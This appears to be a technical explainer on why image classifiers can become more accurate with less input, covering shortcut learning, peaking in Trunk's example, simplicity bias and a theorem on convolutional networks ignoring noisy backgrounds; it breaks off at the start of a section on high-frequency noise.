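# Why using less input information can improve test accuracy: shortcuts, texture, backgrounds and non-robust features in image classifiers

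## What image classifiers use, and why less input should not help

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "container ship". Since 2012 the best classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. Researchers have found that a network sometimes scores higher on a test when it uses less of the picture, for example when it classifies without using the background or surface texture. They have also found that a network loses accuracy without some patterns too faint for people to notice. A gain from less information is surprising because extra information can never hurt a classifier that predicts from the true probabilities.

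### Training and testing

A computer usually stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three values from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A picture of 32 by 32 pixels therefore has 3,072 numbers, and one of 384 by 384 pixels has 442,368. The network turns these numbers into a score for each class, and a last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

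Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs a batch of labelled images through the network and computes a loss, which is large when the network gave the correct labels little probability. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. The procedure does not specify which part of the picture the network should use. The network can learn to use any cue, meaning any kind of information in an image that can help predict its label, if doing so lowers the loss.

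A large network can also overfit, meaning that it fits accidental patterns in its training images. Researchers therefore test it on images not used in training. In an in-distribution test, these images come from the same source as the training images, usually because someone split one collection at random. In a shifted test, the cues relate to the labels differently than in training, as when animals appear against unusual backgrounds.

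Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's most probable class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five most probable classes. Differences in accuracy are in percentage points, so a rise from 80% to 84% is 4 percentage points, even though it removes a fifth of the errors.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Much of the research on cues uses one of two public collections. The larger is the version of ImageNet described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). It has 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each one showed the intended object. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand,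 they found 5 wrong labels. A single object takes up 35.8% of the picture on average, so much of the picture can show its surroundings.

Each ImageNet picture has only one label, even if it shows a strawberry next to an apple, so the organisers ranked competitors by top-5 error. They also kept the test labels secret, so researchers commonly use the validation images as their test set, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did for most of its experiments.

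CIFAR-10 is much smaller and quicker to work with. It has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. The test images were drawn at random, 1,000 from each class, so the standard CIFAR-10 test is in-distribution.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

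A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image and records how well each spot matches. For example, a kernel that responds to circles will find them anywhere in the image (*Exposing Computer Generated Images by Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2017). Later layers apply further kernels to these records and so respond to larger, more complicated patterns. A convolutional network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet challenge in 2012 with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. He, Zhang and colleagues introduced the ResNet in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its extra connections skip blocks of layers, which makes very deep networks easier to train. A combination of several ResNets brought the top-5 error down to 3.57%.

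*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and combines information from all the patches at every layer. Convolution builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, whereas a transformer has to learn most of this from data. Trained only on ImageNet, the early transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. After training on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat the best convolutional networks, and the strongest reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet and 99.50% on CIFAR-10.

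*MAPS* (2026) lists top-1 accuracies on ImageNet of 56.5% for AlexNet, from 2012, 69.8% for a ResNet with 18 layers, and 84.1% for ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent convolutional network. *ViT-5* (2026) reached 86.0% with a transformer trained without outside data. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reached 89.3% with a network first trained on a far larger dataset.

### Why extra input cannot hurt an ideal classifier

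If a classifier had the true probability of every class given its inputs, its most accurate rule would be to predict the most probable class. Adding an input leaves every earlier rule available, because the classifier can give the new input no weight. The best rule for the larger set of inputs is therefore at least as accurate as the best rule for the smaller set.

To put this in symbols, let *X* be the original inputs, *Z* the extra one and *Y* the label. The best accuracy with *X* alone is the average, over all images, of the largest class probability *P*(*Y* = *y* | *X*). Each class probability is an average of *P*(*Y* = *y* | *X*, *Z*) over the possible values of *Z*. The average of the largest values is never smaller than the largest of the averages, so knowing *Z* cannot lower the best accuracy. It raises the accuracy only if some value of *Z* changes which class is most probable. *Pre-Selection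 of Independent Binary Features* (2012) works out this condition for yes-or-no inputs. The argument also covers blurring, cropping and removing colour, because anyone with the full picture can compute the reduced one from it.

Suppose half the pictures in a collection show cows and half show camels. The outline identifies the animal correctly in 80% of the pictures of each species. The background does so in 90%, because nine in ten cows stand on grass and nine in ten camels stand on sand. For a given animal, the two cues go wrong independently. The best possible accuracy is 80% with the outline alone and 90% with both cues, where the best rule is to follow the background whenever the two disagree. If the background were right only 60% of the time, the best rule would be to follow the outline instead, and adding the background would leave the best possible accuracy at 80%.

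The picture changes when the test pictures come from somewhere else:

| Rule | Backgrounds as in training | Backgrounds unrelated to the animal | Backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Both cues, weighed by the training probabilities | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Both cues, weighed by each test's own probabilities | 90% | 80% | 90% |

The bottom row shows the ideal classifier, which never does worse than the top row. A real network is more like the middle row, because it has learned about backgrounds only from its training pictures.

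### Where the argument breaks down

One reason is that a real classifier has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of examples, and each additional input gives it more to estimate. 37steps' *peaking summarized* illustrates this with a small set of sonar recordings. The classifier had ten training examples per class and gave each new recording the label of the closest one. Its average error fell as it used more features, up to about 15, and then rose.

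A larger training set fixes that problem, but it does not fix a difference between the training and test data. Another million photographs of cows on grass would only make the classifier in the middle row of the table rely more on grass.

A network may also learn an easy cue and leave a better one unused. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which networks relied more on simple features with an accidental link to the label than on more informative features that were harder to learn. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) partly attribute this to cross-entropy, the standard loss function, which does little to drive further learning once a simple predictor works. Removing the easy cue could then, in principle, raise accuracy even on an in-distribution test, provided that the harder cue is better and the network learns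 it.

Finally, hiding some information during training can act as a regulariser, meaning that it discourages overfitting. The 2012 ImageNet winner used dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each training step. Birchfield lists dropout among the standard remedies for overfitting, along with data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Krizhevsky reports that augmentation cut an early convolutional network's test error on CIFAR-10 from 18% to 11%. This is only weak evidence about the effect of hiding information, because some common alterations, such as mirroring, hide nothing. Information is also hidden only during training, so the network still classifies test images from its full input.

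### Shortcut learning

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. In their main example, a network recognises cows in ordinary photographs but fails when a cow stands on a beach, because it relies on grass to identify cows. One network made the opposite mistake and labelled a green, hilly landscape with no animals in it as a herd of grazing sheep.

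A shortcut is a rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same source, and fails only when conditions change. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on new images even from the same source. The intended rule, which is the one people had in mind when they set the task, still works when conditions change.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network without convolutions easily learned to classify new images with the same arrangement. Its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, so it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

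No in-distribution test could have exposed this. On images from the original source, the rules for shape, location and size all give the same answers, so they get the same score however many images the test contains. In real photographs, the cues sometimes disagree. A few cows stand on beaches, and some of them will appear in the test set. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. If one in fifty has an unusual background, a network that relies on backgrounds misclassifies about one image in that class, and the error looks like any other. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes shortcuts as cues that fail within particular subgroups of images, which an overall average can easily hide.

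Exposing a shortcut therefore requires testing on shifted data. Geirhos and colleagues say a good test differs clearly from the training data, has a definite right answer and is hard for current models. Pure noise would be a drastic change for a network trained on photographs, but it has no right answer. They also concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Grass is a good cue for a classifier whose camera is fixed above a pasture, and ignoring it would lower accuracy, as in the first column of the table. But a mark that identifies the hospital stops helping a chest X-ray classifier when the classifier is used at a different hospital.

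Three of the same authors argue in *Shortcuts*, an essay for general readers in The Gradient, that ImageNet does not really require a network to recognise the object, because the background, the texture or some less obvious cue is often enough. Their claim is about what the dataset permits, so finding out whether a given network depends on such a cue requires experiments, most of which remove some of the input information.

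### Three ways to use less

One way to give a classifier less information is test-time removal, in which a researcher deletes a cue from the images shown to a trained network, for instance by painting the background grey. The weights stay the same, so any change in the predictions comes from the change in the image. But a grey background may be unlike anything in the training set, so a fall in accuracy could mean that the network lost useful information or that the unfamiliar image caused errors. A rise in accuracy is harder to attribute to unfamiliarity, and suggests that the deleted cue was misleading.

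Training-time removal means training a network on images in which the cue has been deleted, or left visible but made uninformative. For example, showing cows and camels equally often on grass and on sand would make the background uninformative. The network can adapt and perhaps learn a cue it would otherwise have neglected. The comparison is now between two networks with different training, so the outcome depends on how well each one learned.

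A network can also receive the whole image and learn to ignore part of it, so that its prediction stays the same when that part changes. Some of this is desirable, since a cow is still a cow if it moves to the left. The network's design can encourage this, and according to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut in the stars-and-moons task. Training on uninformative backgrounds can have a similar effect, so removing information during training often produces a network that ignores it. Because the whole image still goes in, researchers have to find out what the network ignores by changing one cue at a time and checking whether the prediction changes.

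## Theory: when extra inputs make a learned classifier worse

The best possible rule never loses accuracy when it gains an input, but a classifier has to learn its rule from examples. Long before deep learning, researchers noticed that extra inputs could make the learned rule worse. They called this peaking, because accuracy first rises with the number of inputs and then falls. 37steps' *The peaking paradox* mentions a 1969 case in which Ullmann's character recogniser became less accurate after the number of features passed a certain point, though more training samples helped.

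### The Hughes effect

Peaking is also known as the Hughes effect, after the mathematical analysis in Hughes (1968), *On the mean accuracy of statistical pattern recognizers*. In Hughes's model, measurements sort objects into a finite number of cells, and more or finer measurements create more cells. The classifier counts how often each class falls into each cell in the training data, then predicts the more likely class for that cell. It cannot tell many objects apart when there are very few cells, but when there are very many, most cells contain few or no training examples, so the counts depend mostly on chance.

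Hughes averaged the accuracy over all possible problems of this kind. He then tabulated the number of cells that gave the highest average for training sets of different sizes, from 2 to 1,000 samples.

Hughes's model was flawed, so peaking in real data still needed an explanation. Van Campenhout (1978), in *On the Peaking of the Hughes Mean Recognition Accuracy*, showed that its peak came from comparing models that are not statistically comparable. As 37steps' *Hughes phenomenon* explains, Hughes treated all sets of cell probabilities as equally likely, separately for each number of cells, so adding a cell changed the mix of problems in the average. A real extra measurement would only split the existing cells and leave the original problem unchanged.

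### Trunk's example

G. V. Trunk published a simpler example in 1979, which 37steps' *Trunk's example* discusses. It has two equally common classes, A and B, and *d* inputs. Within each class, the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The mean of input *i* is 1/√*i* in class A and −1/√*i* in class B, so the means are 1 and −1 for the first input and 0.1 and −0.1 for the hundredth. Every input carries some information about the class, but less than the one before.

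When the means are known, the best rule is to multiply each input by its class A mean, add up the results and predict A if the total is positive. For an object from class A, the total's mean and variance are both *H* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d*, so the error rate is Φ(−√*H*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. As *d* increases, *H* grows without limit, roughly like the logarithm of *d*, so the error rate falls towards zero.

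Now suppose the classifier has to estimate the means from *n* labelled samples. It reverses the signs of the class B samples and averages everything. Each estimate is then the true mean *μᵢ* plus an error *eᵢ* with variance 1/*n*. A new object from class A has inputs *μᵢ* + *zᵢ*, where *zᵢ* is its own random variation. Its total is the sum of (*μᵢ* + *eᵢ*)(*μᵢ* + *zᵢ*), which has four parts:

- the sum of *μᵢ*², which equals *H*;
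- the sum of *μᵢzᵢ*, with mean 0 and variance *H*;
- the sum of *μᵢeᵢ*, with mean 0 and variance *H*/*n*;
- the sum of *eᵢzᵢ*, with mean 0 and variance *d*/*n*.

If the total is roughly normal, the error rate is about

Φ(−*H* / √((1 + 1/*n*)*H* + *d*/*n*)).

The term *d*/*n* causes the peaking. The *d*th input adds 1/*n* to this term however little information it carries, but adds only 1/*d* to *H*. Eventually the noise outgrows the signal, and the error rate approaches 50%.

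| Inputs (*d*) | Error with 10 samples | Error with 100 samples | Error with known means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 7.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 38% | 18% | 0.1% |

The best number of inputs increases with the amount of data. The formula gives about 23 inputs for 10 samples, 156 for 100 and 1,350 for 1,000.

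Regularisation can remove the peak. One way is to shrink the estimated mean of input *i* by multiplying it by *n*/(*n* + *i*). With ten samples, this keeps 91% of the first estimate but only 1% of the thousandth. The error then keeps falling as inputs are added, reaching about 5% at 10,000 inputs, compared with 7.0% for the best *d* without shrinking.

This remedy requires knowing which inputs are most informative, which people rarely do, according to 37steps. Adding the inputs in random order removes the peak, but it also removes the good results that came before it. Ranking the inputs by how well each separates the training data gives good results with fewer inputs. But a weak input can look useful by chance in a small dataset, so no classifier is completely safe from peaking.

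Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, proved a more general result for classifiers that treat inputs as independent. If the total separation between the classes grows more slowly than √(*p*/*n*), where *p* is the number of inputs and *n* the number of samples, the worst-case error approaches 50%. This can happen even when classification would be perfect if the class means were known. Their motivating example was tumour classification, which often uses thousands of gene measurements from only tens of patients. They recommend keeping only the inputs whose averages differ most clearly between the classes, which improves accuracy on new samples from the same source.

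### A background that stops matching

More samples reduce the noise in Trunk's example, but they do not help if a cue's relation to the label changes. Suppose a classifier must distinguish two equally common classes. An object cue is right 90% of the time, and the background matches the label in 95% of the training pictures. The two cues' errors are independent.

The background and the object cue disagree in 14% of the training pictures. In these disagreements, the background is right more often (9.5% of all training pictures, compared with 4.5% for the object cue), so the best rule for the training data is to always follow the background. This rule is 95% accurate on an in-distribution test, and dropping the background would lower accuracy by 5 percentage points.

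On a shifted test, the rule's accuracy equals the new match rate, so it is less accurate than the object-only rule when the match rate is below 90%. The gap is 10 percentage points at a match rate of 80% and 40 points at 50%.

How much a shortcut hurts depends partly on what else the network has learned. Suppose a second, independent object cue is also right 90% of the time. The best rule now follows the background unless both object cues point to the other class, and it scores 98.1% on the in-distribution test. If the background's match rate is *q*, the rule's accuracy is 81% + 18% × *q*. Without the background, the two object cues still give only 90%, because one of them has to break every tie, so the background does harm only if *q* falls below 50%.

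### Simplicity bias

Networks often learn little beyond the easiest cue, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied it with artificial data that let them control how difficult each cue was. They measured a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. For a linear cue, positive examples have values from 0.1 to 1 and negative examples from −1 to −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. The values of a "5-slab" cue fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so the boundary needs four pieces.

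In one dataset, each example had one linear cue and 49 more complex "5-slab" cues, any one of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, the researchers shuffled the values of selected cues among the test examples, which removed their connection to the label. Shuffling the linear cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the 5-slab cues left it unchanged. A wider network still relied only on the linear cue when there were 249 complex ones. The networks could learn the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when the researchers removed the linear cue before training.

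Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear cue, a 3-slab cue and many inputs of pure noise. Training put almost all the useful weight on the linear cue and left the weights on the 3-slab cue close to their small starting values.

They then tested images closer to photographs, each joining a handwritten MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks, including a ResNet, relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the photograph with one from the other class had no effect, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

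In these experiments, ignoring the complex cues did not lower in-distribution test accuracy, because the simple cue predicted the label perfectly. The researchers therefore made the linear cue noisy, which limited it to 95% accuracy, and combined it with 7-slab cues that each allowed 100%. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples from the same source, and their accuracy fell to chance when the noisy cue was shuffled. Networks trained without the noisy cue reached 100%, so removing it raised in-distribution accuracy by about 5 percentage points, even though the training set was large enough to learn the better cues.

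A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not fix the problem, though Shah and colleagues note that some other form of training might. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-photograph task and reports that networks can use the photograph when a spectral analysis of training picks out the most important features.

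Simplicity only partly explains which cues a network relies on. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a cue predicts the label from its "availability", or how readily a network picks it up. A network can rely on a very available cue over a more predictive one. The paper's theory predicts this bias for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, but not for a linear network.

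Two papers analyse availability by approximating a network with a kernel method, a classifier that learns only how to weight a fixed set of features. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut was more available when it matched the label more often, so availability is not fully separate from how well the shortcut predicts the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) calculates that, for the network to learn the shortcut faster at the start of training, the shortcut's strength times (2*α* − 1) must exceed the strength of the intended cue, where *α* is the share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label. If the shortcut matches the label in 95% of examples, it needs to be only about 11% stronger than the intended cue.

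### When networks stop relying on a shortcut

A network's early preference for a shortcut need not last. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) tracks how a network learns two cues over the course of training. Every input is +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two inputs differ. Neither of these predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a share *λ* of the examples, called the counterexamples.

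The weights on both cues grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut's weight starts far ahead. Once the network classifies most examples correctly using the shortcut, those examples contribute little to the loss, and the network almost stops learning the intended cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if counterexamples are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% on the counterexamples. This happens even when the training data would be enough to learn the intended cue if the shortcut were absent.

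In their simulations with more counterexamples, the errors on these examples eventually pushed the shortcut's weight back down, and some of the network's units began to learn the intended cue after about 500 steps. Other units kept the shortcut, so the network never lost it completely.

For a simplified network with one unit, the researchers calculated when the intended cue overtakes the shortcut. With *γ* = ln((1 − *λ*)/*λ*) and a starting weight *w* on the intended cue, this takes a time of about

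ln(√*γ* / *w*) / (2*λ*(1 − *λ*)*γ*),

measured as the number of steps times the learning rate. For *w* = 0.001, the time is about 18 with 10% counterexamples, 84 with 1% and 570 with 0.1%. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that this is relevant to a common remedy, discarding training examples in which the shortcut works, because doing so raises the share of counterexamples.

The size of the training set also affects which rule a classifier learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total includes the bits needed to describe the rule and the bits needed to correct its predictions. The rule's description has a fixed length, but the corrections take more bits as the number of examples grows. A simple rule therefore needs fewer bits in total on a small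 dataset. A more complicated but more accurate rule needs fewer once there are enough examples that the bits it saves on corrections exceed the extra bits needed to describe it.

For example, if a cue is right 90% of the time, encoding each label given the cue takes about 0.47 bits. If it is right 99% of the time, this falls to about 0.08 bits. If the more accurate rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives a shorter total description after about 2,600 examples.

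Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, with a label that depended on whether the digit was small or large. In the first experiment, the digit's colour was a simple shortcut, and networks switched from colour to shape when they had enough data. In the second, the images carried watermarks that predicted the label better than shape did, but only for a network that had memorised many patterns. With more data, the networks switched from shape to watermarks, which would fail in a new setting. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually. More data can therefore stop networks from relying on a shortcut if the intended cue is more predictive in training, but not in the earlier example, where the background was right more often than the object cue.

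*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (Truong and Truong, 2026) proposes that weight decay, which slightly shrinks all the weights at every training step, determines when a network stops relying on a shortcut. The theory assumes that relying on a shortcut requires larger weights than relying on the intended cues. Moderate weight decay should then slowly move the network away from the shortcut, while weak decay should leave the network relying on it and strong decay should prevent learning.

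One experiment used CIFAR-10 pictures with coloured borders that indicated the class. When the border was correct for half of the training pictures, a small convolutional network scored 78.2% on pictures without borders. Its accuracy fell to 58.5% when the border was correct for 95% of the training pictures, and to 10.2%, about chance, when it was always correct. Having wrong borders on just 5% of the training pictures therefore raised accuracy by 48.3 percentage points.

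The evidence for weight decay is weaker. The small network did best on borderless pictures with weak decay, at 58% to 69%, against 55% to 58% with moderate decay. A ResNet did best with moderate decay, as predicted, at 78.1%, against 73.9% with weak decay and 74.7% with strong decay. But on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the group where the model does worst) was no higher than 9.3% at any setting. The paper also contradicts itself about the weights. In one argument for why networks learn shortcuts first, it assumes that shortcuts need smaller weights, although elsewhere it assumes they need larger ones.

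### What the models leave out

Trunk's inputs are independent, and the classifier estimates a separate weight for each. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, and a convolutional network reuses the same kernels across the whole picture. A larger picture therefore does not add new weights for every pixel, and the *d*/*n* term does not directly apply.

Simple models can also have very many inputs without harm. Extra inputs hurt in Trunk's example because each is less informative than the last. If every input had means of 0.1 and −0.1, the same formula with ten samples would give an error of 38% at 100 inputs and 0.1% at 10,000. *Interpolating Discriminant Functions in High-Dimensional Gaussian Latent Mixtures* (2022) describes related results, in which a classifier with far more inputs than samples fits its training data perfectly and still has close to zero error on new data.

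Some error curves fall, rise and fall again, a pattern called double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to experiments from 1989. For certain linear classifiers, the error peaks when the number of inputs equals the number of training samples, then falls as the number of inputs grows. Other classifiers, such as the support vector machine, showed no peak in the early experiments. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) notes that regularisation can prevent this peak and warns against confusing it with the older kind of peaking.

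Making a network larger is also different from giving it more input. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) proved that adding features helps in a model equivalent to a shallow network in which only the last layer learns. But the network computes those features from the same input, so the result does not show whether including the background helps.

In the simplicity-bias experiments that joined a digit to a photograph, each cue had its own half of the image, whereas shape, texture and colour in an ordinary photograph share the same pixels. The cues in the experiments may also differ far more in difficulty than those in an ordinary photograph. Still, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* found a milder form of the bias in more natural images, where standard vision networks relied on cues outside the object more than the cues' predictive value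 justified.

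## Objects placed on noise: a theorem and its experiments

In Trunk's example, noise builds up because the classifier gives some weight to every input, so ignoring the uninformative inputs would avoid the problem. This is harder in photographs, because the object can be anywhere and the uninformative pixels differ from one picture to the next. In *Local Signal Adaptivity*, Karp, Winston and colleagues (2021) proved that a small convolutional network can learn to find the informative part of each image and ignore the rest, while a closely matched kernel method cannot. They called this ability local signal adaptivity.

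### The patch model

In their model, an image consists of *k* + 1 patches, and each patch is a list of *d* numbers. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One patch, in any position, contains the signal *y* × *w\**, where *w\** is a fixed pattern of Euclidean length 1 that is not given to the classifier in advance. The other *k* patches contain only Gaussian noise numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ* = log *k* / √*k*.

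A convolutional network multiplies the numbers in each patch by the matching numbers in a filter *w* and adds up the products. If the filter equals *w\**, its response to the signal patch is +1 or −1, and its response to a noise patch is a normal random number with standard deviation *σ*. For *k* = 10,000 and natural logarithms, *σ* is about 0.092. The signal stands out clearly, because the response to a noise patch would have to be almost 11 standard deviations from zero to be as large.

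Adding up all the responses loses this advantage. The total noise has standard deviation *σ*√*k* = log *k*, which is 9.2 here, while the signal is 1. The sum therefore has the right sign with probability Φ(1/9.2), or about 54%. Larger images make this worse because log *k* grows. Karp and colleagues put the sum's error at 49% or more, but by this formula that is true only when *k* is above about 10¹⁷.

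The network can solve this problem with soft thresholding, which replaces every response between −*t* and *t* with zero and moves all other responses towards zero by *t*. With *t* = 0.5, the signal patch contributes 0.5 in the right direction, and a noise patch contributes nothing unless its response is more than 5.4 standard deviations from zero. Some noise passes the threshold in about 0.06% of images, but it is usually too weak to change the answer.

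The table shows the effect of different thresholds for *k* = 10,000, assuming that the filter matches the signal perfectly.

| Threshold | Noise patches that get through, on average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sum) | 10,000 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 2,800 | 61% |
| 0.2 | 300 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 11 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.0006 | over 99.9% |

A threshold of 0.3 is high enough even though about 11 noise patches still pass it, because only the part of each response beyond 0.3 counts and these small remainders partly cancel out.

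### How training finds the threshold

The network in the theorem has one filter *w* and one bias *b*, and computes

*f*(*X*) = Σ [ReLU(*w*·*Xᵢ* + *b*) − ReLU(−*w*·*Xᵢ* + *b*)],

where the sum runs over all the patches *Xᵢ*. When *b* is zero, the bracket equals *w*·*Xᵢ*, so the network simply adds up the responses. When *b* is negative, the bracket is a soft threshold at |*b*|. Training starts with *b* = 0 and a very small random filter, so the network begins as the plain sum that fails. Each training step uses a batch of new examples and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−*y f*(*X*))). The learning rate for the bias is *k* times smaller than the one for the filter.

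First, the filter aligns with the signal. The signal patch increases the overlap *w*·*w\** by a roughly constant amount per unit of learning rate. The noise patches reduce it, but by at most about |*w*·*w\**| × log³ *k*, which is tiny while the overlap is. The overlap therefore grows until it reaches the order of 1/log⁴ *k*, and it does not fall below that order afterwards. Meanwhile, the noise patches shrink the part of the filter that points in other directions. Random differences between batches add a little back, but this part stays small if the batches are large enough.

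The bias then turns negative. The signal patch pushes *b* up, because a negative bias weakens the signal's contribution, while the noise patches push it down, because a negative bias removes some of their noise from the total. Early in training the filter is so small that the noise hardly matters, and *b* rises slightly. As the filter grows, so do the noise responses, and *b* starts to fall. The central step of the proof shows that while the error is above 1%, enough noise still gets through to keep pushing *b* down.

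Accuracy depends on the ratio of the threshold to the signal's response, |*b*| / (*w*·*w\**). In a simulation with 1,000 noise patches, test accuracy rose as this ratio rose.

The first theorem states that for every *k* above some constant, the trained network misclassifies at most 1% of new images, with high probability over the random starting filter and training examples. The numbers of examples and training steps grow no faster than a fixed power of *k*. The theorem does not give that power or the constant, so we cannot use it to predict how many photographs a real network would need. It also assumes that the signal patch has no noise and that the patches line up exactly with the filter.

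### Why the matching kernel fails

The comparison is with the network's neural tangent kernel. This kernel's fixed features are the rates at which the network's output changes with each weight, calculated before training.

The kernel in the second theorem can have several channels, each with its own random starting filter. That filter and a bias determine which patches the channel counts. Training can change how the kernel weights the numbers inside those patches, and the theorem allows the best possible choice of bias, but the starting filters never change.

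A random filter separates the signal from noise poorly. The theorem assumes *σ*² = 1/*d*, which for *k* = 10,000 means patches of about 118 numbers. A random direction in *d* dimensions typically has an overlap of about 1/√*d* with both *w\** and a noise patch. A channel therefore responds about as strongly to noise as to the signal, and a threshold high enough to remove the noise will usually remove the signal too. The length of a patch does not distinguish them either, since at this *σ* a noise patch has a length of about 1, like the signal patch.

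Karp and colleagues proved that if the number of channels stays bounded as *k* grows, then with probability at least 99.9% over the random starting filters, the kernel misclassifies at least 10% of images whatever its weights and biases, so more training data would not help. The network needs only one channel, because it can turn its filter towards the signal.

The result applies only to this kernel. More channels make it more likely that some starting filter points roughly towards the signal, but the theorem does not establish how many would be enough. It also does not cover the version with infinitely many channels, which often does slightly better in practice.

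### Pictures on plants, animals and Gaussian noise

To test the idea on images, Karp and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 pictures to 16 by 16 pixels and placed each on a 32 by 32 pixel background, where it filled a quarter of the area. They compared a ten-layer WideResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) with its neural tangent kernel.

Some backgrounds were photographs of plants from ImageNet, with brightness from zero (black) to the original level. Others were Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 2. In a third kind, a vehicle appeared in one corner and random CIFAR-10 animals filled the other three. The classifier had to name the type of vehicle, so the animals were distractions unrelated to the answer.

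The table gives accuracy on the strongest background as a percentage of accuracy without background noise.

| Task | Background | Network | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten CIFAR-10 classes | Plants | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Four types of vehicle | Animals | 97.3% | 76.4% |
| Animal or vehicle | Plants | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Animal or vehicle | Gaussian noise | 96.8% | 85.5% |

By the same figures, a black background raised the network's accuracy by 0.2% to 3.3% in relative terms, and the kernel's by 8% to 43%. Deleting the useless background therefore helped the kernel far more than the network, which had already learned to ignore most of it.

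The ten-class comparison probably overstates the value of this ability, because the kernel was the weaker classifier even on black backgrounds. When the classifiers only had to tell animals from vehicles, they were almost equally accurate without noise. The kernel still lost more accuracy as the noise increased, but by a smaller margin than with ten classes.

A further test used 28-by-28-pixel MNIST digits on 42-by-42-pixel Gaussian noise. Without noise, a small network with two convolutional layers did about as well as its kernel, but the kernel again lost much more accuracy than the network as the noise increased. Making the kernel 50 to 100 times wider did not remove the gap. An infinitely wide kernel also did worse than the network on a sample of 20,000 images, so the weakness extends beyond the narrow kernels in the theorem.

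Some indirect evidence suggests that networks do something similar on ordinary pictures. When Karp and colleagues trained a WideResNet on unaltered CIFAR-10, the average share of its units active for a given image fell during training. This is consistent with a threshold that cuts off weak responses, but it does not show that those responses came from backgrounds.

Karp and colleagues also chose the plant and animal backgrounds at random, so a classifier could ignore them without losing useful information. In ordinary photographs, the background often carries information about the class. The experiments do not test shortcuts either, because the researchers did not link any background to a class.

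### Noise in the fine detail

In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied noise that covers the whole image instead of just surrounding the object. This noise affects only the image's high-frequency component, the part that changes quickly from pixel to pixel.

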